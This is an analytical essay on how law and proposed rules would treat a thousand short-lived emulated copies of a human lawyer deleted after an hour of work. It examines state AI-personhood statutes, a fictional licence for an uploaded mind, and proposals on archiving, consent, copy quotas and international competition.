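Whether these measures would cover an emulated human depends on their wording. Idaho's sentence does not define artificial intelligence. The copy's lawyers could argue that her intelligence is not artificial, because evolution and forty years of living produced it and the operator only copied it. The operator would reply that she is a program running on a computer, and that if she isn't artificial intelligence she must be an inanimate object. The operator's reading fits the words more naturally, though it probably doesn't reflect what Idaho's legislators had in mind.

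The copy has a second argument in Idaho. The state forbids anyone to grant personhood to the things on its list, but a natural person does not need a grant. If she was already a human being, she is only asking the court to recognize that. This argument is harder to make in Utah, where the law also forbids recognizing personhood. Under North Dakota's code, a "person" can be an individual, which means a human being, but the term excludes artificial intelligence. A court that thought the copy was both a human being and an artificial intelligence would have to decide which part of the definition prevails.

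Ohio's bill would leave her the least room to argue that she is not AI, because its definition covers software capable of simulating humanlike functions such as learning and problem solving. Her lawyers could object that an emulation does more than simulate, but a judge would be unlikely to read "simulate" so technically. The bill would also declare her nonsentient, which legislators are in no position to know. If Chalmers is right about emulations, she would be conscious.

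The federal constitution overrides state laws. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process, or to deny any person the equal protection of its laws, and a state can't narrow that protection by redefining "person". No court has considered whether an emulated human is a person under the amendment, but if federal courts held that she is, states could not use these statutes to treat her as less than one. The amendment restrains only governments, so the copy would still need a homicide law that covered her to protect her from private companies.

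One of several options Chesterman lists is a law of human exclusivity, under which only natural persons and the institutions they form could be legal persons. Such a law would rule out legal personhood for most AI systems, but whether it excluded an emulation would depend on the meaning of "natural person".

### Asking what the copy can do

A court or legislature that was tired of definitions could look at abilities instead. The law professor F. Patrick Hubbard, in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposed in 2011 that an artificial being should have the right to own itself, unless there is a very good reason against it, if its behaviour shows three things:

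1. It can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication.
2. It has a sense of being a self and cares about carrying out a plan for its life.
3. It can live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest.

The test concerns legal self-ownership, not whether such a being should vote. It looks only at behaviour, which is a practical way to avoid the problem of consciousness, but anyone who agrees with Caplan will think consciousness is the only thing that matters.

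The copy easily passes the first part, since drafting contracts is complex communication. She also passes the third, because she has lived among other people for forty years, even if the operator doesn't let her talk to any of them.

The second part is harder. Hubbard describes a life plan as a plan for living a unique life story over "a relatively substantial period of time". The copy has such a plan, which includes finishing a novel and taking a trip to Venice, but it has only an hour to carry it out. Having so little time does not rule out a life plan in the required sense, because Hubbard's test is about capacity, and a dying man with an hour left has not lost his. If scheduled deletion were enough to fail the test, an operator could turn any person into property by scheduling their deletion.

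Hubbard also requires the being to care about its own survival, which is more troubling because operators have a strong incentive to pick or train people who don't mind deletion. A copy who thinks like Parfit might still pass, because she wants the lawyer's life to continue and believes it will. But a copy could fail if the operator had trained her not to care whether anyone like her survived, and she would then lose her legal protection because of what the operator had done to her. A court using the test would need to ask how she came to be indifferent.

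Hubbard asked whether the law would treat a digital copy of a human as a machine running a simulation or as the same person as the original. Hubbard also asked whether the copy could demand support from the original, as a child can from a parent, and whether the number of copies should be limited, but did not try to answer these questions. In the standing example, a right to support would give the lawyer a thousand dependants, so she would probably want a limit. The operator probably would too if it had to pay the support instead.

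### The standing example under each classification

The classifications overlap, so the same saved state could be treated as personal data in one lawsuit and as an AI system in another, and the operator might rely on both classifications in its defense. Only classifying the copies as natural persons would clearly prevent anyone from owning them. The entries in the table's last column are inferences that no court has tested.

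| If the copies are | Legal basis | What deleting all 1,000 at ten o'clock would be |
|---|---|---|
| Natural persons | The common law of murder, if a copy counts as a human being born alive; the federal definition of "person" leaves this open | Possibly 1,000 homicides, though a court might acquit the first operator for lack of fair warning |
| Juridical persons | A new statute, or a separate company for each copy | Not a dissolution in itself; somebody would still have to dissolve 1,000 companies |
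| Property | The UK's 2025 Act, if a copy is rivalrous enough to qualify | The owner's right; a computer crime against the operator if an intruder did it |
| Personal data about the original | The GDPR's definition of personal data and its right to erasure, if the original is a living natural person | Lawful and perhaps compulsory; the original could demand it and the copies could not object |
| Artificial intelligence systems | The EU's AI Act; the laws of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | No legal wrong to the copies, unless a court decided that they were human beings first |

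## A fictional licence for an uploaded mind, applied clause by clause

Lawmakers wrote none of these rules with copied people in mind, but in 2015 the writer DataPacRat imagined terms designed for them. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* is science fiction in the form of a software manual dated 2040. Its narrator, LoadBear, is an emulation of a man who died in 2028 and whose frozen brain was later scanned. The running copies of LoadBear have put his first saved state online for anybody to download and run if they keep to terms called the Instrument. The copies hope that with enough backups in enough places, he will never be permanently deleted. About 2,400 copies are running, and some 15,000 more are in storage.

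Hanson expects some emulations to let anyone copy and run them, but thinks most would fear that stolen copies would be tortured or enslaved. In *Character concept*, a post on a role-playing game's forum, DataPacRat accepted that someone who gave his mind away like this would have to live with the risk of kidnapping.

DataPacRat's working notes for the story describe an operator who wants to start many copies, run each briefly and delete them. The notes leave open whether the Instrument allows this. The best answer is that it does, but only if each copy, once running, agrees to its own deletion. This condition has to be inferred, because LoadBear never directly forbids deletion.

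### Terms, advice and predictions

LoadBear mixes binding terms with advice and with predictions about his own behaviour. His wording usually shows which is which.

| Answer | Subject | LoadBear's wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.1 | Debt, emancipation, torture, outside contact | A summary of the terms | Term |
| B.7 | Rollback | The Instrument "would require" consent | Term |
| B.9 | Getting rid of an unwanted copy | "recommended procedure" | Advice |
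| B.10 | Agreements made while drunk | Consent requires "a competent mind" | Term |
| G.1 | Expecting deletion | He "will almost certainly" resist | Prediction |

B.9 addresses whether an operator can delete a copy it no longer wants. LoadBear recommends pausing the copy and moving it to a hard drive or, failing that, giving it to someone who will store it, but he does not say whether the operator may delete it. He would also "prefer" storage if an operator runs out of money, although the Instrument "technically" requires the operator to emancipate him in that case. Because B.9 only makes a recommendation, an operator who ignores it does not break the terms by doing so.

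### Debt, torture and contact

Under B.1, an operator may charge a copy for the computing it uses, but the debt must be reasonable, and the copy must either be free or have a reasonable chance of paying it off. In the story, renting a copy costs at least $1.60 per hour of work, and LoadBear advises free copies to charge at least $2. If the operator credits a one-hour copy with $2 and charges it $1.60, the copy has paid in full by the end of the hour. Charging each copy $200 for the storage cards its saved state arrived on would be unreasonable, because at a profit of 40 cents an hour it would need 500 hours to pay that off.

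But paying off the debt is supposed to make the copy free. LoadBear calls copies that still owe money "indentured", and mentions free ones who pool their wages. Waiving the debt doesn't help the operator either, since the copy would then have nothing to work off. In both cases the operator would be deleting someone it no longer has a claim on. If even a bankrupt operator has to emancipate the copy, one that merely wants its processors back has a much weaker excuse for deleting it. The term on debt doesn't mention deletion, but it implies that the copy will go on living after the job.

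An operator who runs a copy for an hour of ordinary office work easily complies with the ban on torture, but the term on contact is harder to satisfy. The operator must give each copy uncensored access to at least one of seven outside bodies, which include the Government of Canada and LoadBearNet Alpha, a network run by other copies. The operator has a financial reason to make that contact very brief. Memory for one copy costs $20,000, but processors that run it at human speed cost only $60. Memory for a thousand copies would cost $20 million. With memory for one copy and $60,000 of processors, the operator could instead run the thousand one after another at a thousand times human speed, so that each copy's hour would last 3.6 seconds. In that time, a copy could send an email but not get an answer from a person. Since the term requires access and not a reply, the operator would probably still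 comply.

That email matters because the Instrument's other protections work badly for short runs. LoadBear warns operators that a copy will stop cooperating, or try to move to another server, if they break the terms. A copy that learns of its deletion at one minute to ten has no time to do either, and the next copy from the same saved state won't remember what happened. If the first copy can warn LoadBearNet, others can at least find out. The network already lists 182 copies that failed to check in and are presumed or known to have been paused or deleted. A single run of the standing example could add a thousand to that list.

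### Whose consent

LoadBear reasons in B.7 that returning a copy to its first saved state undoes it, as if it had never run. Rolling a copy back is therefore much the same as deleting it, or "killing" it in whatever sense applies to someone with many copies, so a rollback requires "that LoadBear's prior consent".

B.7 should be read as requiring consent to deletion too, even though it mentions only rollbacks and an operator may plan to delete the copies without restarting anything. LoadBear requires consent to a rollback because it resembles deletion, so it would be odd if deletion itself required none. In G.1 he also says he expects to resist any deletion he has not agreed to, which supports this reading.

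The operator has a better argument based on the Instrument's purpose. LoadBear wants at least one copy of himself to survive indefinitely, and deleting a thousand one-hour copies does not threaten that. The operator has even added a backup by downloading LoadBear's saved state. But if the survival of one copy were LoadBear's only aim, he would not need terms against torture and unreasonable debt. Those terms protect every copy that runs, including those not needed for his survival.

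If consent is necessary, the wording suggests that one LoadBear cannot give it for all of them. LoadBear requires "a LoadBear's permission" for experimental minds built from his brain data, which any copy could give, but rollback requires the consent of "that LoadBear", the one about to lose his memories. His numbering system also treats copies as separate individuals. If LoadBear.2 saves his state, the first copy started from it is LoadBear.2.1. An operator also cannot make one LoadBear pay another's debts, so it would be strange if one could agree to another's deletion.

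A copy started from the public saved state raises a further problem because, unlike the lawyer who signed the evening before, he does not remember agreeing to the terms. His memories end at the original's death in 2028, before any LoadBear had offered the Instrument to the world. He has to learn from a startup script that he is an emulation and that the terms are in effect. Under B.10, only a competent mind can consent. Few people would want to hold a man to a decision about his own deletion that he made within five minutes of learning he had died twelve years earlier, even if he was sober.

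The operator could start one copy, let him settle in for a few days, explain the job and save his state again. Every copy started from the new state would understand the offer. The operator would still have to ask each one, but if that took 30 seconds, asking a thousand would use about eight hours of computing, or $13 at the story's rental price. The Instrument doesn't cover a copy who agrees and then changes his mind half an hour later. The case for letting research volunteers withdraw applies to him too, and asking all thousand copies again would cost another $13.

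Some copies might well agree. LoadBear says he would sacrifice as many copies of himself as necessary to prevent a catastrophe that threatened humanity. Office work is a much weaker reason, so he might want something in return, such as a donation to the free copies' backup fund.

An operator might also try to find a pitch that no copy refuses. DataPacRat's notes mention "Groundhog Day attacks", in which an enemy secretly runs copies to learn how to manipulate the others. A copy persuaded this way might be sober and competent, so B.10 would not clearly protect him. But B.7 would make the method hard to use legitimately, because every test copy that refused the pitch would also have refused deletion, and the operator would have to keep him.

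### What it would cost to keep them

At the story's rental price, 1,000 hours of work cost $1,600. This price includes rest, since LoadBear bases it on a copy that costs about $7,000 a year to run and is off duty half the time. One-hour copies that work the whole time would need half as much computing, so an operator with its own hardware might pay about $800. This saving of about half is close to what Hanson expects from spurs.

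Storing a full copy costs about $200, so following B.9 for every copy would cost $200,000, or 125 times as much as the work. If eight copies in a thousand refused deletion, storing those eight would cost as much as the whole job. Cheaper hardware would not help. In the notes, DataPacRat predicts an hour of work will cost 19 cents by 2045 and disk space will stay at about 1 percent of the price of memory or less. At 1 percent, a stored copy would cost about $24 in 2045, still about 125 times the price of an hour's work.

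The operator could instead store the shared starting state once, and only the changes for each copy. Some software already does something similar. *Themis* (Son, 2026) describes a tool for testing file systems that saves the state of a whole virtual machine and duplicates only the blocks of memory that later change. The time needed to restore the machine is therefore proportional to the amount of memory that changed, not to the machine's total size.

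Storing only the changes would save little space if nearly all of the copy's state changed, and LoadBear suggests that it does. He advises against running a copy partly from a hard drive because the computer has to update nearly the whole state "quite often". After an hour, a complete file of changes might be almost as big as the copy.

Much of that change is presumably passing electrical and chemical activity, and a brain's lasting memories seem to depend on slower changes. According to *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage*, more than 5 percent of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths that hold most of the cortex's excitatory synapses, are replaced every day, or about 0.2 percent an hour. If lasting changes altered the same share of a copy's 100 petabytes, an hour's lasting changes would take up about 210 terabytes and cost 42 cents to store. This estimate is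 crude because synapses also change in strength without being replaced.

The true figure could be far lower. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) cites an estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second. Someone who remembered everything at that rate for a hundred years without sleeping would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes. An hour of memories would take up 4.5 kilobytes, roughly a two-page letter. But nobody knows how to separate that hour's memories from the rest of a brain.

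A copy restored from his lasting changes alone would wake up much as a patient does after an anaesthetic, rather than resume in the middle of a thought. Someone who thinks survival requires a mind to develop directly out of its last state might object. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and hardly anyone thinks the patient who wakes up is somebody new.

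The least resource-intensive method is to replay the hour from a record of the copy's inputs. Programmers already do this with ordinary software, using tools like the one in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017). Son replayed a test on a virtual machine nine times, and the machine's memory and disk matched exactly each time. Cook estimates that the human senses take in about a billion bits a second, or 450 gigabytes an hour.

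| What the operator stores | Data per copy | Cost for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full final states | 100 petabytes | $200,000 |
| Lasting changes only | about 210 terabytes | about $420 |
| Sensory input, for replay | about 450 gigabytes | about 90 cents, plus computing for each hour replayed |

The last two methods also need the starting state, which the operator already has. Unlike replay, storing the lasting changes doesn't put the copy through the hour again, and it adds only about a quarter to the $1,600 cost of the work. An operator who could do this would have little excuse for ignoring B.9. Storing the changes would also make emancipation more practical. Sending a full copy to another server takes about 50 hours on a home connection, but if the server already held the starting state, sending the 210 terabytes of changes would take about six minutes.

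### Agreeing in advance to forget

In the notes, DataPacRat also proposes a service based on "complete amnesia". An emulation publicly agrees to let someone make a backup, run a copy for a set number of hours, delete it and start again from the backup. DataPacRat suggests hiring such copies as waiters or secretaries who can't repeat what they overhear. People could also use the service to do as they liked for an evening without embarrassment, and armies could use it to guide missiles.

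This fits B.7 better than the standing example does, at least if the LoadBear who signs is also the one who works. He makes the agreement, the customer saves his state, he serves at the dinner, and the customer rolls him back. He is plainly "that LoadBear", and he consented before the rollback. If the customer instead starts ten waiters from the backup, each is a new LoadBear, and on the strict reading each has to agree for himself. In both cases, a public record would let anyone check that a LoadBear was sober and knew what he was agreeing to.

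The service conflicts with the term on outside contact, because a waiter with an uncensored line to the Government of Canada can repeat everything he hears. LoadBear allows a competent copy to waive the Instrument's terms, so the waiter could give up outside contact for the evening, but then he couldn't report the customer for mistreating him. If the customer instead trusted him to use the line only for complaints, there would be less reason to delete him, except as a precaution against hackers and subpoenas.

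Hanson describes a "safe" that might help. Copies enter it and examine a secret, and only one bit, a yes or a no, comes out. The waiter could similarly send an outside body one bit at the end of the evening to report whether the customer had kept to the terms, without revealing what he had heard. He would still have to waive the term granting uncensored access, but he would be giving up much less.

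A copy that has consented to deletion may still be hard to employ in its last minutes. According to G.1, a LoadBear who has agreed to deletion tries to leave final words for the others, which a customer paying for secrecy would want to prevent. Copies that can't send a message tend either to stimulate their own pleasure centres until the end or to put on their favourite music and scenery and aim for a dignified exit. LoadBear admits that he has few examples, because most deletions leave no time for either. An operator who told its copies that they would stop at ten might get less than an hour's work from them.

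The story also has a less drastic technology, an "amnesia mode" in which an emulation forms no new memories. A waiter in this mode could forget the evening without being deleted, but a patent keeps the mode out of LoadBear's free software until 2053. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* describes another arrangement, in which a person agrees to be a "temporary copy" who helps a permanent version and then retires. Retirement would protect a secret only if the retired copy agreed to keep quiet or lived somewhere without outside contact.

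### The answer in the story's courts

An operator could comply with the Instrument and still break the law. DataPacRat's notes sketch how several countries treat emulations in 2040, and those countries' rules give very different results.

In Canada, an emulation is born when it starts running. Its age is the time it has run, measured in outside time or experienced time, whichever is less. It becomes an adult after running for eighteen years without a pause at human speed or faster, and a new copy starts from zero. Every one-hour copy is therefore a minor, even though he remembers being an adult. His consent may satisfy B.10, which is about competence, not age, but a Canadian court might well refuse to let someone legally less than an hour old consent to his own deletion. To wait until he was an adult, the operator would have to run him for eighteen years at about $7,000 a year, or $126,000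 in total, for one hour of work. Pausing him under B.9 would also interrupt the years he needs to become an adult. New Zealand counts only experienced time, so a fast copy can become an adult in a few months, but a one-hour copy would still be a minor when deleted.

Under a Finnish ruling, an emulation is a continuation of the person whose brain was scanned, so a copy is an adult from the start. The operator might argue that consent from one LoadBear is consent from all of them, because all are the same man. Even if a Finnish court accepted this, the operator would still have broken B.7, which requires the consent of the particular copy. The ruling could also count against the operator, because each copy that continues the original person's life may have that person's right to life. According to LoadBear, Finland is still trying to reconcile the ruling with human rights treaties and with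 emulations' ability to copy themselves.

America treats emulations much like corporations. They can own property, bring lawsuits and face criminal charges, but they can't vote. Legislators have not said what counts as murdering one, and a case is heading to the Supreme Court. An operator with a thousand recorded consents would have a good defence if other LoadBears sued it for breaking the Instrument. The same consents might not protect it from a murder charge, so until the court rules, it would be safer to store the copies than to delete them.

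Most of the story's other countries have no specific laws about emulations. In some, authorities have charged people who run them with producing malware, and in others, operators delete emulations without legal consequences. A copy about to be deleted there against his will could still write to LoadBearNet, but he would need an answer before ten o'clock.

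## Rules proposed for emulated and other digital minds

LoadBear's Instrument covers only copies of LoadBear, and it depends on operators accepting its terms. A general rule would also protect people like the lawyer, who never drafted terms for her own copies. Campaigners, philosophers and science fiction writers have proposed such rules, but no country has adopted one. Some proposals would give rights to each copy, or to all of a person's copies together. Others would put duties on the operator, whatever the copies turn out to be.

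### Rights for each copy

In December 2015, Zoltan Istvan, then a candidate for US president, presented a six-article Transhumanist Bill of Rights at the Capitol in Washington (Fuller 2016, *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*). Its first article gives humans, cyborgs and sentient artificial intelligences (those that can feel) a right to achieve an indefinite lifespan. Supporters have since rewritten the Bill. The second version gave all sentient entities a right to life, according to MercatorNet's *Do transhumanists need a bill of rights?*. The Bill is now in its third version, according to *Transhumanist Bill of Rights* on Istvan's website.

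If the copies in the standing example are sentient, an operator who deletes them at ten o'clock against their will violates that right 1,000 times. It is less clear whether a copy could waive the right. MercatorNet interpreted the second version as also including a right to end one's own life, but the chair of the U.S. Transhumanist Party has explained that its wording refers to ending involuntary suffering.

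The original Bill doesn't mention copies. Its third article lets people do whatever they want with their own bodies and minds as long as they hurt nobody else. A lawyer who thinks her copies are herself could cite it to defend deleting them, while a copy who thinks she is somebody else could cite it to object. According to BioEdge, the second version allows people to make "mind clones" but forbids cloning anyone without permission. Combined with the right to life, this would let the lawyer start as many copies as she liked, but nobody could delete an unwilling one. Neither provision sets terms for a copy meant to last an hour.

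*Copy Rights* (Sandberg, 2001) considers how equal rights for a person and their copy would affect property. It is worldbuilding for Orion's Arm, a collaborative fictional setting, not a legislative proposal. In some of the setting's legal systems, the person and their copy are both legal persons with equal rights to the person's property. In others, copying creates a kind of corporation in which they have an equal say and which they can split up if they part ways.

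In the running example, the lawyer's £500,000 house would have 1,001 owners at nine o'clock, each with a share worth about £500. Under majority voting, the copies could decide at half past nine to sell the house and spend the money on computing for themselves. Few people would agree to be copied on those terms without first making sure the copies could not claim any of their property. Sandberg later asked in Live Science whether inactive backups should have shares too. If they did, an operator who archived the copies at ten would leave the original with a thousand inactive co-owners.

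### Rights for the copies together

Other legal systems in Sandberg's entry give rights to the "dividual", meaning all of a person's copies together. The dividual owns the property. Erasing one of its copies illegally is "nothing more than vandalism", and erasing one as a legal punishment is a kind of fine. If one copy robs a bank, the whole dividual has to answer for it in court.

Under this system the operator would do nothing wrong at ten o'clock, provided that the lawyer's signature counts as the dividual's consent. An intruder who deleted the copies at half past nine would owe her compensation, much as he would for damaging her property. But she would also be liable for anything a copy did during the hour. If one of them inserted a ruinous clause, the lawyer would have to defend a decision she did not remember, and the only person who could explain it would have been deleted. Hanson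 notes that archived copies can help a court find out what someone knew or intended, so joint liability might give originals a selfish reason to insist on archiving.

Joint rights, held by the original and her copies together as one "dividual", make sense if deleting a copy is only forgetting. If each copy is a separate subject, joint rights let a group whose interests may differ from hers decide whether she lives. Someone also has to speak for the group. If the majority decides, the copies can outvote the original and cancel their own deletion. If the original decides, a copy who is afraid of being deleted has no complaint of her own, and even an operator who tortures her has only damaged something that belongs to the dividual.

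In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims from an abandoned book project, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make the narrower suggestion that related copies of a mind might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. They compare such copies to the earlier and later stages of one person's life. The lawyer and her copies could then jointly own the contracts and share the blame for bad drafting, while each kept her own claim to go on living. This seems a better division than the dividual's, because many copies can share a reputation but not each other's fear.

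Sandberg also describes intermediate systems. In one, copies have a right to life, so nobody may delete them against their wishes, but they might not have a right to property. The lawyer would then keep the house, but a copy would have a right to keep running and no money to pay for the computer.

### Duties for the operator

If the operator has to pay, or at least treat the copy decently, a court may not need to decide whether the copy is a person. In a 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation, Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In Live Science, he recommends assuming that an emulated animal can suffer as the real one does, and giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out its pain systems. He also thinks it is better to assume that emulated people feel and deserve rights, even if we have doubts.

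Sandberg also expects that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations whom their makers have a duty to look after. If a copy of the lawyer woke up confused at nine, the operator might not be allowed to delete her and try again. Sandberg is unsure whether the makers could store such an emulation while they worked on a better one, or whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup will replace it. The lawyer's situation is close to that of the volunteer, so although these proposals require the operator to treat her well during the hour, they leave it unclear whether the operator may delete her at the end.

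Bostrom and Shulman hold that if a digital mind has moral status, its developer and whoever causes a particular copy to exist have a duty to consider its welfare. An operator who only rented the lawyer's saved state would be responsible for every copy it started. They also hold that nobody should use a mind for work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. Consent is not enough, though, because one unusually compliant person could create an enormous exploited underclass by copying herself.

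Bostrom and Shulman list "frequent killing and replacement" among the features of current AI training that would be extremely unethical if done to humans. Running the lawyer's copies for an hour and replacing them looks much like this. But Bostrom and Shulman also describe an inspector, itself a digital mind, who searches private computers, reports any crimes and discards its memories of the search. They evidently don't object to all erasure, and they set no rule for a human copy made to do an hour's work.

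A well-meaning operator may not be enough to protect a copy, because she depends on whoever controls the computers for everything she sees and hears, and that person can sell the company or go bankrupt. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an institution modelled on child protection services, with access to privately owned computers. Human inspectors would be too slow for a copy who experiences an hour in 3.6 seconds, so they would need software to intervene for them or have to rely on records afterwards.

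The Carboncopies Foundation works towards whole brain emulation. The summary of its *Ethics Framework* covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. It raises the question of who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, but contains nothing about short-lived copies, deletion or storage.

Zack Davis has criticised Bostrom and Shulman's list for adapting the language of human rights to beings it does not fit. Davis argues that people want freedom and resent coercion because evolution gave them certain needs, whereas an AI's makers choose its needs. Davis imagines a politician's campaign training bots to argue with voters online. The bots keep posting after the election, and everyone wants them gone. A right to free speech is a poor guide here, because a mind trained only to post might experience silence as a human experiences suffocation.

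This criticism is weaker for the lawyer's copies than for the bots. The copies inherit her evolved fears and attachments, so a human right to life protects something they probably want. The criticism becomes stronger if the operator trains the copies. If many rounds of training made them dread an unfinished contract more than deletion, a right to stop work at any time would do little for them. They would have needed protection from the training. Davis did like one of Bostrom and Shulman's practical suggestions, archiving AI systems instead of deleting them.

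### Archiving every copy

Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing the states of the most advanced current AI systems, without claiming to know whether these systems have moral status. They think an operator would ideally save the full state of every run at every step, but that this would probably cost far too much. They would settle for permanently storing the final state. If even that is too expensive, the operator should keep enough information to reconstruct the final state exactly, such as the original model, the random numbers and everything that users typed. They suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of the budget on storage may be reasonable.

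In the lawyer's case, the rule protects the chance that someone will one day resume her with the changes she went through during her hour intact. Archiving her differs morally from deleting her only to the extent that this could really happen. At the prices in LoadBear's story, 0.1 percent of a $1,600 job is $1.60, which would pay to store the sensory input needed to replay all 1,000 hours, but not the copies' final states. The budget would therefore push operators towards storing the input, and restoring a copy would mean putting her through her hour again.

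Hanson is more optimistic, estimating that a save every five subjective minutes would be affordable. In the standing example, that means twelve saves per copy, or 12,000 in all, though the rule needs only the last save of each run. If twelve saves cost no more than an hour's pay, one costs at most a twelfth of that, whereas each of LoadBear's full copies costs as much as 125 hours of work. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,500, so nobody can yet say whether the rule would be trivially or prohibitively expensive. Frequent saving is also cheaper if new saves overwrite old ones, which a duty to store copies permanently would not allow.

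An operator could technically follow the rule by encrypting the archives and then losing the key, or by selling them to a storage company that soon closed. An auditor could check that a file was intact without running it, by comparing it with a short digital fingerprint recorded at ten o'clock, but this would not show that anyone intended to resume the copy. The rule also conflicts with uses that depend on secrecy. If an operator archives Bostrom and Shulman's inspector before erasing its memories, the archive contains everything the inspector saw. Such archives would need a trustee to hold the key, or several trustees who each held part of it.

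### Vetoing copies and asking to continue

The Transhumanist Bill's ban on cloning people without permission amounts to a veto on copying. It protects originals from theft, a serious danger for people whose minds are files. Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating a digital mind can be equivalent to kidnapping. The veto may also benefit emulations psychologically, since Hanson expects those who can veto copies to feel that their existence is more their own.

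The lawyer in the standing example has already agreed, so the veto does not protect her copies. An honest operator would have to do little more than ask the original, and give up any saved state if she had changed her mind. A dishonest operator could ask once and treat every later restart as covered by the same permission, so the rule would have to count each start from a saved state as a new copy.

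A veto also needs protection against training that makes people stop using it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could examine the effects of later changes and approve or reject them. If the operator had trained the lawyer to be more willing, it would have to run a copy of her saved before the training and let that copy judge the result. But each review would start another copy, and somebody would have to decide what happened to her after her verdict.

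A right to continue on request helps the copy directly. Sandberg's intermediate system, which forbids deleting copies against their wishes, comes close to this. Each of the lawyer's copies could decide at five to ten whether to stop. The cost depends on how many copies ask to continue, which an operator could not know without first starting some.

The operator can reduce the cost by running the copies slowly. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand copies at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as one at full speed. Each would experience less than nine hours per calendar year. To a copy, her husband would seem to age a decade in under four days, and she could not hold a conversation with him. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's ideas raises the question of whether emulations should have a right to live in real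 time so they can interact with the rest of society. Without a minimum speed, an operator could grant every request while giving the copies almost no experienced time.

An operator could also discourage copies from asking to keep running by offering them only a bleak existence, such as life in an empty virtual room. Many copies might prefer deletion. The low number of requests would then make the operator look considerate, so a regulator would need to know what the copies had turned down.

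### A minimum run and a limit on numbers

A legislature might instead require every copy to run for a minimum time, for example one subjective year. This would protect copies from operators who treat them as disposable, and give them time for things that take longer than an hour, such as making up with a brother. The operator in the standing example would probably respond by starting one copy and giving her all 1,000 tasks. At forty hours a week she would need about 25 weeks, but at a thousand times human speed these pass in a little over four hours of outside time, so the client would get the contracts the same day. The work would need two or three times as much computing, because the operator would lose the saving that Hanson expects from spurs.

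A required minimum run is less attractive on the forgetting view, which says that deletion gets worse the longer a copy has run. The rule therefore works best together with archiving or a right to continue. By itself, it might reduce the number of deletions but make each one a greater loss.

How an operator could get around the rule depends on whether it counts outside time or subjective time. If it counts outside time, the operator can run a copy for her hour of work and then slow her almost to a stop for the rest of the year. Under a rule that counts subjective time, the operator can leave her in a waiting room once the work is done. An operator could also start one copy, roll her back every hour, and register her as a single emulation who had been running for a year. To prevent this, the law would have to treat a rollback as the end of a run.

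Limits on the number of digital minds have wider support, mainly because of how mass copying would affect everyone else. Sandberg, in Live Science, worries that people could stuff ballot boxes with copies of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds who reliably support a cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. A universal basic income would also require limits on reproduction much sooner for digital minds than for biological people. By the same reasoning, a right to continue would probably need a limit on copying, since somebody would have to pay for each copy who used it.

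Limits would conflict with a right to copy oneself. Orion's Arm's *Universal Declaration of Sophont Rights*, another piece of worldbuilding, gives every intelligent being the right to make static or active copies, and requires any population control to be fair and unbiased. A quota of ten copies per person might meet that requirement. If the quota covered all the copies an operator ever started, it would rule out the standing example of the lawyer. If it covered only copies running at the same time, an operator with fast hardware could run the lawyer in a hundred batches of ten and finish in six minutes. An operator could also hire a hundred lawyers and make ten copies of each. Just as many copies would be deleted, although no single person could fill the market while complying with the quota.

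Enforcing a quota on copies would require inspectors who can find hidden copies on private computers. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could limit copying, but that the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. Punishing short-lived copies would not help, because they already expect to be deleted soon. Bostrom and Shulman note that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group may not fear personal punishment, so penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who created them. They also suggest the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, to remove a motive for making them. The copies would then have fewer rights because of an offence their operator committed.

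### Competition between states

An operator who dislikes these rules can move to a country without them. Shulman thinks this would put pressure on governments as well as companies. An economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed willing copies to be deleted and replaced could soon have more economic and military power than its neighbours. The neighbours might abandon their rules to keep up, or the less regulated country might spread its values by force. Shulman expects copies who accept deletion to eventually predominate unless some form of global governance can control the competition.

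The strength of the pressure depends on how much a rule reduces output or slows growth. Shulman says the gain from always working with fresh copies might be a one-time increase in output. If a country gives up a one-time 2.5-fold increase, and its economy doubles every four weeks, it will reach any given size about five weeks later than its rival. The gap in power would matter in a war, but it would not keep widening. Shulman expects larger gains from repeated rounds of teaching and selection, and a ban on deleting the copies that are not selected could slow growth. If one economy doubled every four weeks and another of equal size every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year.

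Competition would therefore threaten some of these rules more than others. Archiving copies at 0.1 percent of the budget would hardly slow anyone down. A right to keep running at full speed, or a minimum running time for every experimental copy, could be ruinous for a country that adopted it alone.

Bostrom and Shulman accept much of this argument. They warn the most ethically concerned companies and countries not to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and would prefer several parties to act together. In 2023 they thought it was too early to call for government regulation of digital minds, and recommended research and voluntary steps first.

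Countries that agreed on a common rule would still have to check one another's computers. Shulman proposes joint teams of emulated inspectors, drawn from every party to a treaty and regularly reset to an earlier saved state. A treaty against short-lived copies that relied on such teams would need to exempt the inspectors, and any country that wanted to keep running other short-lived copies would then have a reason to label them as inspectors.
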